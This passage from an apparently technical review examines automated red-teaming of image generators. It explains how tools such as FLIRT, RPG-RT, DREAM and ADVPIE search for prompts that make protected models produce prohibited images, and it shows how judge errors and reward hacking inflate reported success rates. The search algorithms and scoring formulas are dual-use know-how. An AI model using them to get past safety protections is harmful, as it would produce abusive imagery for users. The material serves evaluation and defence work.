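In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Xue, Chen and colleagues had language models propose, program and refine the tests. Each test idea produced ten pictures and succeeded if at least one showed the removed concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, 68 per cent of the ideas succeeded. Longer removal training cut this to 39 per cent, and on the larger SDXL model the figure was 32.5 per cent. On the first of these models, the removed concept appeared in 51 per cent of the new system's pictures and 46 per cent of those from the older tool, Ring-A-Bell. For nudity, Ring-A-Bell had the higher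 rate, at 84 per cent compared with 67 per cent.

These re-tests still rely heavily on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Newer open-weight models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent, instead of the noise. *BEM* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) presents a removal method for these newer models. On a test for bloody gore, 14.4 per cent of its results were unsafe, compared with 53.9 per cent for the method it builds on.

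Their robustness tests reused prompts from *Prompting4Debugging*, Ring-A-Bell and another tool. Adaptive searches produced those prompts, but they are now a fixed test set, and a good score may only mean that they do not suit the new model. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that methods built for Stable Diffusion do poorly on FLUX, partly because its text encoder is different. A developer of a velocity model should be able to run a new search by matching velocities instead of noise predictions, which would be a better test than reusing old prompts.

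### Would a user ever type such a prompt?

A successful search on ordinary tokens shows that the protected model can still produce the content from text, but not how often users will come across that text. The search had a prohibited picture to aim at, thousands of updates and the model's weights, while users of a hosted service have at most the picture. In one of the controls in *Prompting4Debugging*, prompts made of 16 random tokens defeated ESD in about 1 per cent of cases, which gives a rough idea of how rare failures are without such help. This is not an estimate of everyday risk, because real users don't type random tokens.

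A prompt can spread once it is found, and it may work on models it was not made for. In early 2024, Chin and colleagues took prompts that had defeated all four protections in their study and tried them on commercial services. Of these prompts, 31 per cent produced prohibited pictures on Midjourney and 9 per cent did so on DALL·E 3.

Many of the prompts are barely readable. Chin and colleagues concede that theirs can lack linguistic coherence, but argue that a prohibited picture is a failure whatever text produced it. That is a good argument when testing whether removal worked, but a team deciding which filter to improve needs prompts that users might actually write. Tools that produce readable prompts are more useful for that. In the 2026 tests by Xue and colleagues, prompts written directly by GPT-5 revived removed concepts in 13 per cent of pictures on average. The rate was 56 per cent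 for airplanes, 7 per cent for nudity and zero for Superman, so a gradient is hardly necessary for some concepts.

The missing outer filters are the more serious weakness in this evidence. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* ran the same prompts through an ESD model with and without Stable Diffusion's image filter on the output. The filter cut the success rate from 36 to 9 per cent for nudity but only from 54 to 49 per cent for violence, as expected, since its forbidden concepts are all sexual. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video service Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the tool's original nudity prompts, and the researchers had to edit them before any got through. A failure rate for the bare model can therefore greatly overstate the risk in a hosted product, but only for content that the filters cover. For open weights, where the filters are optional,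 the bare-model rate is much closer to the actual risk, and anyone who downloads the model can run the same search as its developer.

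## Prompt search that needs only the images returned

Black-box search tools can't use the image generator's gradients, so they have to use the judge's scores to guide the language model that writes the prompts. The tools differ mainly in whether they use the scores to change the examples given to the language model, its weights, or the probabilities of individual words before it writes the next prompt.

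### Changing the examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an Amazon tool that uses GPT-Neo to write prompts. GPT-Neo is a small language model that continues whatever pattern its input contains. A round with the most successful of the tool's four update rules goes as follows.

1. The writer reads an instruction and four example prompts, then writes a new prompt in the same style. People write the first examples by hand.
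2. The image generator draws a picture from the new prompt.
3. Two classifiers, one for nudity and one for inappropriate content in general, each estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe.
4. If either classifier flags the picture, the software adds the two probabilities. A prompt with a higher total than the weakest current example takes that example's place.
5. The writer reads the updated examples, and the next round begins.

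Suppose the four examples have totals of 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. A new prompt that scores 1.1 replaces the one at 0.7, and the writer then imitates a slightly more effective set. A new prompt that scores 0.6 changes nothing. The writer's weights stay the same, so the examples hold everything the tool has learned.

Mehrabi and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting prompts, which together covered seven kinds of content, including violence, hate and self-harm. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85 per cent of FLIRT's prompts produced an unsafe picture, compared with 34 per cent for an earlier method that chooses its examples only once. Against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the figures were 41 and 14 per cent. The target models are from 2022, so these results are out of date, but later studies still use FLIRT as a baseline.

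The total in step 4 can include other goals, each with its own weight. When Mehrabi and colleagues added a reward for inoffensive wording, the share of toxic prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 83 to 7 per cent and the success rate from 93 to 54 per cent. On the weakest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, however, toxic prompts disappeared and the success rate rose from 85 to 98 per cent.

### Prompts that look harmless

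A search that scores only the image tends to drift towards prompts that openly ask for forbidden content. Such prompts reveal little about a service that would block them at the first filter. A prompt that looks innocent gets past this filter, so it also tests the image model and the output check.

*ART* (2024) gives a second reason, which is to protect ordinary users. Most people who use an image generator don't want to see prohibited images, but they may get them anyway if an innocent request can produce them. Blocking the request is a poor fix because the user asked for nothing wrong, so the owner has to improve the model or the output check instead.

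*ART* describes a tool that uses two models. A "guide" takes the current prompt and picture and generates advice on changing the prompt, and a "writer" revises the prompt to follow that advice. To train them, the researchers searched a public gallery of prompts and pictures for 81 keywords. They kept about 15,600 prompts that text classifiers had classified as safe but whose pictures an image classifier had flagged.

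They then used the tool to generate 255 prompts in each of seven categories. Four text classifiers checked each prompt, and the target model generated five images from every prompt that passed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56 per cent of all prompts passed the text check and produced at least one flagged image. The figure was 44 per cent for Curiosity, a prompt generator trained by reinforcement learning, and 30 per cent for Groot, which rewrites openly harmful prompts. The tool's success rates on the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL were 58 and 63 per cent. These results are also dated, and the researchers tested the models without filters.

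The success count was also generous, because a prompt succeeded if any of six classifiers flagged any of its five pictures, which gave 30 chances for a false alarm. Even ordinary photo captions succeeded 6 per cent of the time by this measure, which *ART* attributes mainly to oversensitive classifiers.

The tool deliberately steers its prompts towards harm, so the 56 per cent doesn't measure how often innocent requests fail. The captions are a better guide to everyday requests, but there are only 255 of them and too many false alarms to give a usable estimate of the risk.

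### Retraining the writer

The two models in *ART* are trained before the search starts and then stay fixed. RPG-RT, which Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) present in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, keeps training its prompt-writing model on the target's responses. In each round, this model rewrites every starting prompt 30 times, and RPG-RT sends all the rewrites to the target. The main experiment uses 95 nudity prompts, so each round takes 2,850 requests.

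The software then compares rewrites of the same prompt in pairs. One that produces a prohibited picture beats one that produces a harmless picture or a refusal. If both pictures are prohibited, or both harmless, the higher score wins:

score = harm + 2 × similarity.

Here, similarity means how closely the picture matches those that an unprotected model draws from the original prompt. Without this term, the writer could turn every request into the same reliable prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a training method, then adjusts the writer's weights to make the winning prompts more likely, and the next round starts with the retrained writer.

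Cao and colleagues tested 19 systems, most of them versions of Stable Diffusion with different protections. They generated 30 images for each original prompt and counted success per image. RPG-RT did better than all six other tools on 18 of the systems, and Ring-A-Bell beat it on the other. RPG-RT's success rate ranged from 98 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 14 per cent on a system with three protections at once, where FLIRT's rate was 6 per cent.

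RPG-RT was also tested on violence, discrimination, politicians and trademarks. Against Safe Latent Diffusion's "Strong" setting, it succeeded in 77 per cent of images for nudity but only 11 per cent for politicians. In a test on DALL·E 3 with just ten starting prompts, 31 per cent of the images were violations. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model.

*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between searching for prompts and retraining the model that writes them. This model adds up to 15 tokens to an existing prompt. For each position, the search tries several candidate tokens, generates an image for each and keeps the four best versions. The prompt-writing model then trains on the successful additions. The search also favours readable text and penalises wording that simple prompt filters would block.

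The comparison covered four protected versions of Stable Diffusion, with separate tests for nudity and violence. AutoPrompt had the highest success rate in five of the eight tests, and Prompting4Debugging, a white-box tool, had the highest in the other three. On the nudity test for AdvUnlearn, a concept removal method, AutoPrompt reached 30.5 per cent and Prompting4Debugging, the next best, reached 9.5 per cent. All prompts had to pass a word filter, which put the older tools at a disadvantage because their designers had not prepared them for one.

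Before training, Liu and colleagues added the same short handwritten phrase to every prompt. In a control with no search, this phrase alone succeeded 32 per cent of the time on the nudity test for ESD, compared with 61.5 per cent for the full tool. On the violence test for another protected model, Receler, the phrase alone succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the full tool 44 per cent. Anyone who evaluates a search tool should first run its starting material without the search, because otherwise successes due to the designers' own wording will be credited to the search.

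### Training on a whole distribution

*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a writer to represent a probability distribution over prompts, in which varied prompts that produce prohibited pictures are the most likely. After training, the testers can draw as many prompts from the writer as they like without searching again. The paper objects to searches that improve one prompt at a time because they keep the final prompt and discard the other information they gather, so the next run may repeat the same mistakes or end with much the same prompt.

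Training tries to make this quantity small on average:

−(match) + λ × (similarity between prompts) + (1/β) × log p(x)

- The match measures how closely the picture fits a written description of the forbidden content.
- The second term penalises prompts that resemble each other in meaning.
- p(x) is the probability with which the writer produces prompt x. This term discourages the writer from concentrating on a few favourites.
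- λ and β set the strength of the last two terms.

The software can't calculate a gradient through a hosted image generator, so it estimates one. It shifts all the writer's weights θ slightly in a random direction Δ, generates a batch of prompts and pictures, and calculates the average L of the quantity above. It then does the same with a shift in the opposite direction. The estimate is

g = [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / 2ε × Δ,

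where ε is the size of the shift. If the first shift gave the better result, the weights move in that direction. Single estimates are noisy, so DREAM averages several of them early in training and later combines each new one with its predecessors.

The writer was Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter language model, and training took about 12 hours on A100 graphics processors. Li and colleagues then drew 1,024 prompts from the writer and made three pictures from each. A prompt succeeded if a classifier flagged at least one of its three pictures, and the same classifier was used for every tool. The results below are for sexual content on two older models. Similarity is the average over all pairs of prompts, and a lower value means more variety.

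| Prompts from | Success, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Similarity | Success, ESD | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 51.5% | 0.49 | 9.5% | 0.49 |
| ART | 14.9% | 0.48 | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| FLIRT | 91.8% | 0.77 | 17.1% | 0.64 |
| DREAM | 92.2% | 0.50 | 72.1% | 0.56 |

On the unprotected model, FLIRT succeeds as often as DREAM, but its prompts are much more similar to one another. The two tools' success rates differ more after concept removal. ART's 14.9 per cent is far below the 49 per cent that its developers reported for sexual content on the same model, but they used six classifiers and five pictures per prompt. Changing the judge can change the tools' ranking as well as their scores.

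Li and colleagues also tested DREAM on six other kinds of content, including hate and self-harm, and on newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3. Its success rates were mostly around 90 per cent. Two combinations of filters and protected models lowered the rate to 53 and 37 per cent. But Kharlapenko and colleagues found that almost none of the prompts released with DREAM got through on OpenAI's commercial models.

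### Changing the odds of individual words

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* presented ADVPIE, a tool that involves no training, in September 2026. The writer is a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts both text and images, and the judge is a smaller model of the same kind.

1. The target draws a picture from the current prompt.
2. The judge rates the prompt and the picture separately, from −1 for harmless to 1 for very harmful, and explains each rating in words.
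3. The software adds the prompt to a list of the most successful so far if it deserves a place, and compares its picture score with that of the previous prompt. The writer receives both pieces of information along with the judge's explanations.
4. The software combines the two ratings into one score and assigns it to every token in the prompt. Each token keeps an average of all the scores it has received.
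5. While the writer composes the next prompt, the software makes tokens with a high average more likely and tokens with a low average less likely.

The combined score in step 4 is

s = 0.8 × (image harm) − 0.2 × (text harm).

Suppose a harmless-looking prompt with a text rating of −0.5 produces a picture rated 0.9. Then

s = 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

If the same picture came from an openly harmful prompt with a text rating of 0.9, the score would be 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. Subtracting the text rating rewards innocent wording. But because the picture counts four times as much as the text, an openly harmful prompt can still outscore an innocent one that produces a milder picture. The tool therefore needs a separate text filter to discard prompts that are too explicit. In most of the tests, this filter was OpenAI's moderation service.

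Step 5 changes the writer's logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token. For a token with a positive average *s̄*, the new logit is

ℓ′ = ℓ + α × s̄ × σ / (1 + β × n),

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that point, n counts repetitions of the token, and α and β are both 0.5. For a token with a negative average, the software leaves out the division. If σ is 2, a token with an average of 0.82 and no repetitions gains 0.82, which multiplies its odds by about 2.3. After four repetitions the factor is only 1.3. This stops the tool from writing the same successful prompt over and over. A token with an average of −0.4 has its odds cut by a third however often it appears.

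Giving every token the whole prompt's score is crude, since "the" gets as much credit as the word that mattered, but averaging over many prompts reduces the error. In tests on sexual content with a protected version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate was 37 per cent for the full tool and 25 per cent without the changes to token probabilities. The rate fell to 21 per cent when the writer had neither the list of successful prompts nor the comparison with the previous prompt, which was lower than with no structured feedback at all.

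The main experiment covered 11 categories. GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless starting prompts for each category, and every tool had 20 rounds to refine each prompt, with three pictures per round. This gives 6,600 prompts and up to 19,800 pictures per target. A prompt succeeded if it passed the text filter and the judge flagged at least one of its pictures. For the commercial Stable Diffusion service, the company's own moderation replaced the text filter.

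| Target | ART | FLIRT | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 31% | 41% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safety training | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with safety training | 15% | 21% | 24% |
| Commercial Stable Diffusion service | 30% | 29% | 38% |

These figures come from LLaVA Guard, a judge that was not used in the search. The study also reports rates from Gemma 3, which is a less independent check because it also guided ADVPIE's search. ADVPIE's lead over FLIRT is small on three of the five targets, and the comparison used a version of FLIRT improved with ADVPIE's scoring rule.

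For both tools, human annotators confirmed far fewer failures than the software reported. On the four downloadable models, a majority of three annotators agreed in only 11 to 15 per cent of ADVPIE's cases that the prompt looked harmless and the picture was harmful. For FLIRT, the figure was 4 to 6 per cent on the three models that allow a clear comparison. ADVPIE's advantage therefore looks larger when people judge the results than when the software does.

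### How many weaknesses has a search found?

A search can have an excellent success rate and still be nearly useless if it keeps repeating its best prompt. In one of FLIRT's tests, which used a different language model to write the prompts, 87 per cent of the prompts succeeded but only 3.9 per cent were unique, or about 39 out of 1,000.

When a tool finds the same weakness a hundred times, one repair should remove all hundred failures. Until then, the 99 duplicates mostly take up reviewers' time. They can also distort priorities, because a minor problem that is easy to trigger will look more important than a serious one that turned up twice.

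Researchers measure the variety of prompts in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of unique prompts, but changing a single word makes a prompt unique. Self-BLEU, one of the two measures in *ART*, compares the word sequences in each prompt with those in the others, so it catches small edits but misses paraphrases. Similarity between embeddings also catches many paraphrases. Li and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to rate variety, and the ratings for DREAM's prompts were close to those for human-written ones.

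The average similarity can still be misleading. If 100 prompts fall into two groups of 50, with a similarity of 0.95 within each group and 0.15 between the groups, the average over all pairs is 0.55. That is about the same as for many of DREAM's results, although the collection contains only two ideas. A tool's failed prompts may also vary a great deal while its successful ones are all alike, so testers should calculate similarity for the successful prompts separately.

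For someone who has to fix the failures, it is more useful to sort confirmed finds into groups that seem to share a cause and then count the groups. Ecologists do something similar with species. If *pᵢ* is the share of finds in group *i*, the effective number of groups is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²).

Ten groups of equal size have an effective number of 10. If one group contains 91 of 100 finds and nine other groups contain one each, the effective number is only 1.2, because the search has concentrated almost entirely on one weakness.

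The nine isolated finds, each the only one in its group, make up about 9 per cent of all finds. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, that share is roughly the chance that the next find will belong to a new group. If the chance is close to zero, the search has probably exhausted what it can reach from its present starting points, but it may still have missed weaknesses that a different search would find.

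Testers can track coverage separately from variety, because even a very varied set of nudity prompts provides no information about deceptive pictures of politicians. They can keep a table with a row for each rule and a column for each way of using the product, such as typing a request or editing an uploaded photograph. Each cell records how many requests the search made and how many distinct failures it found. A cell with 2,000 requests and no failures is limited evidence that the generator follows the rule in that use, while a cell with no requests is a gap in the testing. Every tool in the experiments described here searched only over text prompts, so the column for uploaded photographs would be empty.

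### What each tool needs

The published experiments differ widely in what they require before and during a search.

| Tool | Starting material | Training | Images in the published set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | A few handwritten prompts | None | 1,000 per run |
| ART | About 15,600 prompts and their unsafe pictures | Two models, before the search | 255 per category, plus up to five per prompt for scoring |
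| RPG-RT | 95 prompts and an unprotected model | After every round | 2,850 per round |
| AutoPrompt | Existing prompts, 50 unsafe pictures and a list of unsafe words | Alternates with the search | About 684 per training prompt |
| DREAM | A description of the forbidden content and a few examples | About 300 steps | About 20,000 for training |
| ADVPIE | 30 generated prompts per category | None | Up to 1,800 per category |

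The figures for AutoPrompt and DREAM are estimates based on their published settings, and assume one picture for each prompt that the software scores. AutoPrompt requires 12 pictures for the first token and 48 for each of the other 14, so a single pass over the 100 training prompts that Liu and colleagues used for violence would need about 68,000 pictures. This is practical on a team's own hardware but could be slow and expensive through a commercial interface.

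All six tools can treat the target as a black box, but most of them need more access to the language model that writes the prompts. ADVPIE has to change that model's token probabilities, and DREAM and RPG-RT have to change its weights, so testers need a model they can run themselves. They also need one that won't refuse the task. *ART* reports that GPT-4 and most of the other language models it tried refused to help prepare its training data.

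Training is worthwhile when a team wants many prompts for the same target. Cao and colleagues gave their trained writer 94 new starting prompts, without further training, and its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 was still 97 per cent. On a version of Stable Diffusion with an image filter, the rate was 38 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on the original prompts. But those targets had not changed since the training. After a new release or a stricter filter, what the writer learned may no longer suit the system, and the team would then have to repeat at least some of the training.

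FLIRT and ADVPIE are easier to restart after a change because the models that write their prompts need no training. But in a longer run on one protected model, ADVPIE's success rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, while the main experiment used only 20. A team that stops after 20 rounds to save money may miss failures that more rounds would have found. A fair comparison between two releases requires the same number of requests and the same starting prompts for each.

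## How reliably software recognises a failure

An automated search depends on a judge, first to choose prompts and then to measure the success rate. The judge's errors make the measured rate wrong, and those made during the search also change what the tool looks for.

### How a search learns the judge's mistakes

Suppose a tool tries 1,000 prompts with one image each, and ten of the images break the rule. The judge catches seven. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 harmless images, or about 20. The tool now has about 27 apparent successes, of which about 20 are mistakes. It imitates all of them in the next round, so it produces more harmless images of the kind the judge wrongly flags.

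Safety mechanisms make this worse because they block many of the real violations but let through the harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for violations. Prompts that exploit the judge therefore keep earning high scores, while prompts for prohibited images get refused. A search is most likely to pursue these false positives when the generator is well defended.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that harms the real goal. The paper examines the training of image generators, which uses the same kind of score as red teaming but for a different purpose. A model trained on a measure of human taste scored better on taste but became worse at drawing what the prompt asked for. A model trained with an object detector as the reward followed the prompt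 better but scored worse on taste. Combining the two rewards helped only partly, and every version produced distorted objects. The researchers also tested the taste measure on 202 pairs of images, each with one distorted and one clean image. It scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, which is hardly better than chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for the same problem in red teaming of text models. People read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints 78 per cent beside that count, apparently by mistake.) Some attacks had used a judge's scores to guide the search, while others had tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But the sample left out every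 answer that the first judge had rated safe, including the obvious refusals, so these judges would probably do better on a normal mix of answers.

### What people saw in 1,300 images

Measuring how good a judge is requires comparing its decisions with people's. Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 images from several generators and stages of their search. Annotators marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only the last label counted as a violation. Images labelled by more than one person had three or four annotators.

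The study measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.24 means 62 per cent. The table gives the results for DALL·E 3 and the precision and recall of the study's own judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The kappa for nudity is a range because it varied between generators.

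| Category | Explicit violations | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 53 of 189 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Self-injury | 19 of 112 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Graphic violence | 25 of 130 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Suicide | 19 of 91 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Hate | 25 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The human labels are not very reliable either. All the annotators came from the research team, which had built a competing search tool and would benefit if earlier judges looked inaccurate and the failures its own tool found were confirmed. They also worked without detailed rubrics or examples, which probably lowered agreement. For comparison, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for two people who labelled 400 generated images, although they only had to choose between safe and unsafe.

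Annotator agreement on hate and suicide is low enough that a precision of 0.47 is hard to interpret, because another annotator might have called some of the false alarms violations. On the newer GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, a single annotator labelled 60 images per run for these two categories, so nobody can calculate agreement. Kharlapenko and colleagues sensibly rank tools only by their results for nudity.

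### Five judges on the same images

Most earlier tools relied on small classifiers such as NudeNet, a nudity detector, or on older vision-language models such as InternVL2. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran these on the labelled images at the thresholds used in earlier papers. They gave Gemini strict written criteria instead, and counted an image as flagged if Gemini scored it at least 0.7 out of 1. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, for nudity.

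| Judge | DALL·E 3 (53 violations in 189 images) | GPT-Image-2 (21 in 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 |

InternVL2 found nearly every violation on GPT-Image-2, but only because it flagged about 60 of the 64 images. NudeNet's flags were usually right, but it missed 92 per cent of the violations on DALL·E 3 and 76 per cent on GPT-Image-2.

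Gemini was the best of the five, but it still made many mistakes. Suppose it flags 25 images from GPT-Image-2. At a precision of 0.68,

25 × 0.68 = 17

of them are real violations and eight are false alarms. At a recall of 0.71, these 17 are only part of the total, which is

17 / 0.71 ≈ 24,

so Gemini has missed about seven more. The 25 flags are close to the true total of 24 only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Someone who reads only the total would think that the judge was nearly perfect, while the engineers would be investigating eight harmless images and know nothing about seven real failures. Multiplying the number of flags by the precision, a common correction, gives 17, which is a fair count of confirmed violations but too low as an estimate of all of them.

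These figures come from small samples. Recall on GPT-Image-2 is 15 of 21 violations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 86 per cent.

The recall on DALL·E 3 is probably too high, because the researchers chose images for the main nudity set by Gemini's own score and included extra high-scoring ones. Missed violations are among the low-scoring images, which such a sample underrepresents. The published figures imply that Gemini caught 37 violations on DALL·E 3 and missed 16. If flagged images were three times as likely as the others to enter the sample, those 16 would stand for 48, and recall would be

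37 / (37 + 48) = 44 per cent.

A team that checks its own judge should label a random sample of the images the judge passed, as well as images it flagged, and weight the results to account for how often it sampled each group.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of judge. On a slightly different set of 582 images from three generators, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70 to 95 per cent but cut recall from 84 to 39 per cent. For the DALL·E 3 images in that set, recall fell from 77 to 9 per cent.

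Some capable models are poor judges because they refuse to assess many of the images. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582 images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) counts an image as unsafe whenever its judge declines to score it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, that rule would produce at least 242 violations in a set where people found 216.

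The rate of agreement with people can hide all of this. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three image checkers with human labels and chose the one that agreed on 89.2 per cent of images, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed on 59 per cent. But on the GPT-Image-2 set above, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 67 per cent of images, since 43 of the 64 had no explicit violation.

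Results from text models offer little guidance on which kind of judge to choose for images. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a specialised classifier found 97 per cent of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose language models found between 6 and 65 per cent. But on images from DALL·E 3, the specialised NudeNet had the worst recall of the five judges.

### Swimwear and ruined pictures

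A judge can also be wrong about what counts as a violation. *ASCG* (2026), a paper on suppressing unwanted content, shows NudeNet labelling swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe. A developer who trusts these labels may suppress ordinary pictures, which leads to over-refusal.

The same paper describes the opposite error, in which a protection ruins the picture, a detector finds nothing to flag, and the protection gets credit for safety. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* likewise warns that a low flag rate does not prove that the picture still shows the requested scene. The judge therefore also has to check that the picture shows the rest of what the prompt requested.

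OpenAI's grader judges each image ten times and takes a vote, which should average out random variation. Voting won't correct a consistent error, such as mistaking swimwear for nudity.

### Earlier tools, scored again

To see how much a judge can distort published results, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier tools with their usual judges, then had Gemini score the same images. The tools were Curiosity, RPG-RT and FGPI, which trains its prompt writer on feedback about earlier attempts.

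| Tool | Success by its usual judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI, rebuilt from its description | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The second row is a fair comparison because both figures are shares of the same 75 prompts. In the third row the denominator changes from prompts to images, which makes the fall look much steeper than it was. Three images can come from one to three prompts, so RPG-RT's success rate by prompt fell from 52 per cent to between 3 and 9 per cent. That is still a large fall, by a factor of between 6 and 17, but dividing the printed percentages gives a factor of more than 150.

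NudeNet, the judge used to measure the 52 per cent, had a precision of 0.67 on the labelled DALL·E 3 images, the same as Gemini's. Yet Gemini rejected nearly everything that RPG-RT had found using NudeNet. One explanation is that a judge becomes less precise than it was on ordinary images once a search starts selecting for its mistakes. A team should therefore check its judge on images from the search itself, and again as the search changes. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this in pilot runs, revising their criteria whenever the search found a loophole, and then froze the criteria before making comparisons.

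The researchers also replaced the reward in each tool's training with Gemini's score. On the FLUX.2 set-up with a permissive filter, Curiosity's share of violating images rose from 0 to 13 per cent and the FGPI version's from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent. Training with the original reward had barely improved FGPI's prompt writer, which scored 2.5 per cent untrained. RPG-RT's share on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

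These gains are probably real in part, but Gemini both provided the reward during training and judged the results. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* calls a similar double use of NudeNet a circular dependency. Some of Curiosity's 13 per cent could be images that fool Gemini instead of NudeNet, and only human review of those images could show whether this happened. The main success rates for *RISE*, the study's own search, are based on human review.

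The study concludes that errors by judges, reward hacking and successes tied to particular starting prompts account for most of the high rates in earlier papers. Its evidence on the judges is good, but it comes from new runs of the tools, not the images behind the original claims. RPG-RT's published rate of 31 per cent on DALL·E 3 came from ten starting prompts that are not public, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used 33 others. Three other tools came within four percentage points of their published rates on older models but scored zero on DALL·E 3, according to both their own judges and human reviewers. Judge errors cannot explain that difference, which is probably due to the commercial service's stronger defences.

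### One search, three verdicts

As an independent example, *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* reports the results of its ADVPIE search under three judges: Gemma 3, LLaVA Guard and Google's SafeSearch.

| Target | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% |
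| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safety training | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with safety training | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% |
| Commercial Stable Diffusion service | 50.5% | 38.0% | 1.2% |

The captions of the detailed results confirm that all three columns are percentages, even though the values in the last column are low enough to suggest a different scale. On FLUX.1-schnell, the same search therefore succeeded on more than half of its prompts or on almost none, depending on the judge.

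The paper attributes SafeSearch's low rates to its cautious settings and narrow coverage, mainly adult content and violence. Coverage can't be the whole reason, because SafeSearch also gave a much lower rate for sexual content, which it covers. On the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, its rate for sexual content was 3.5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent from Gemma 3 and 37 per cent from LLaVA Guard. The choice of classifier also changed which method ranked higher on the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. FLIRT scored above ADVPIE with Gemma 3, by 33.3 to 30.5 per cent, but slightly below it with LLaVA Guard, by 24.1 to 24.7 per cent.

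The rate of human-confirmed failures among ADVPIE's finds depended on how many annotators had to agree. On FLUX.1-schnell, all three annotators confirmed a failure in 2 per cent of cases, a majority did in 11 per cent, and at least one did in 37 per cent. The term "human-verified" is therefore ambiguous unless the report also states the agreement rule.

### Several attempts per prompt

If each image has a probability *p* of being a violation, and the images are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* images is a violation is

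1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

For a 2 per cent chance per image and three images per prompt, this gives

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent.

The headline figure has almost tripled, although the generator is no less safe than before. With 30 images per prompt, the figure would be 45 per cent.

Images from one prompt are not independent, because some prompts work often and others never do. If 2 per cent of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, the share of prompts that succeed would stay at 2 per cent however many images the tester made. Real results fall between this case and full independence. In the re-scored FGPI run, 2.9 per cent of images were violations and each prompt had five attempts, so independent images would have produced successes on about 14 per cent of prompts. Only 6.7 per cent of prompts succeeded, because the violations were concentrated in a few of them. The formula alone therefore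 cannot convert a published rate per image into a rate per prompt.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. RPG-RT made 30 requests for each of its 33 prompts. If a prompt counted as a success as soon as NudeNet flagged one image, a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent per request would be enough to produce the reported 52 per cent, even without a single real violation:

1 − (1 − 0.024)³⁰ ≈ 52 per cent.

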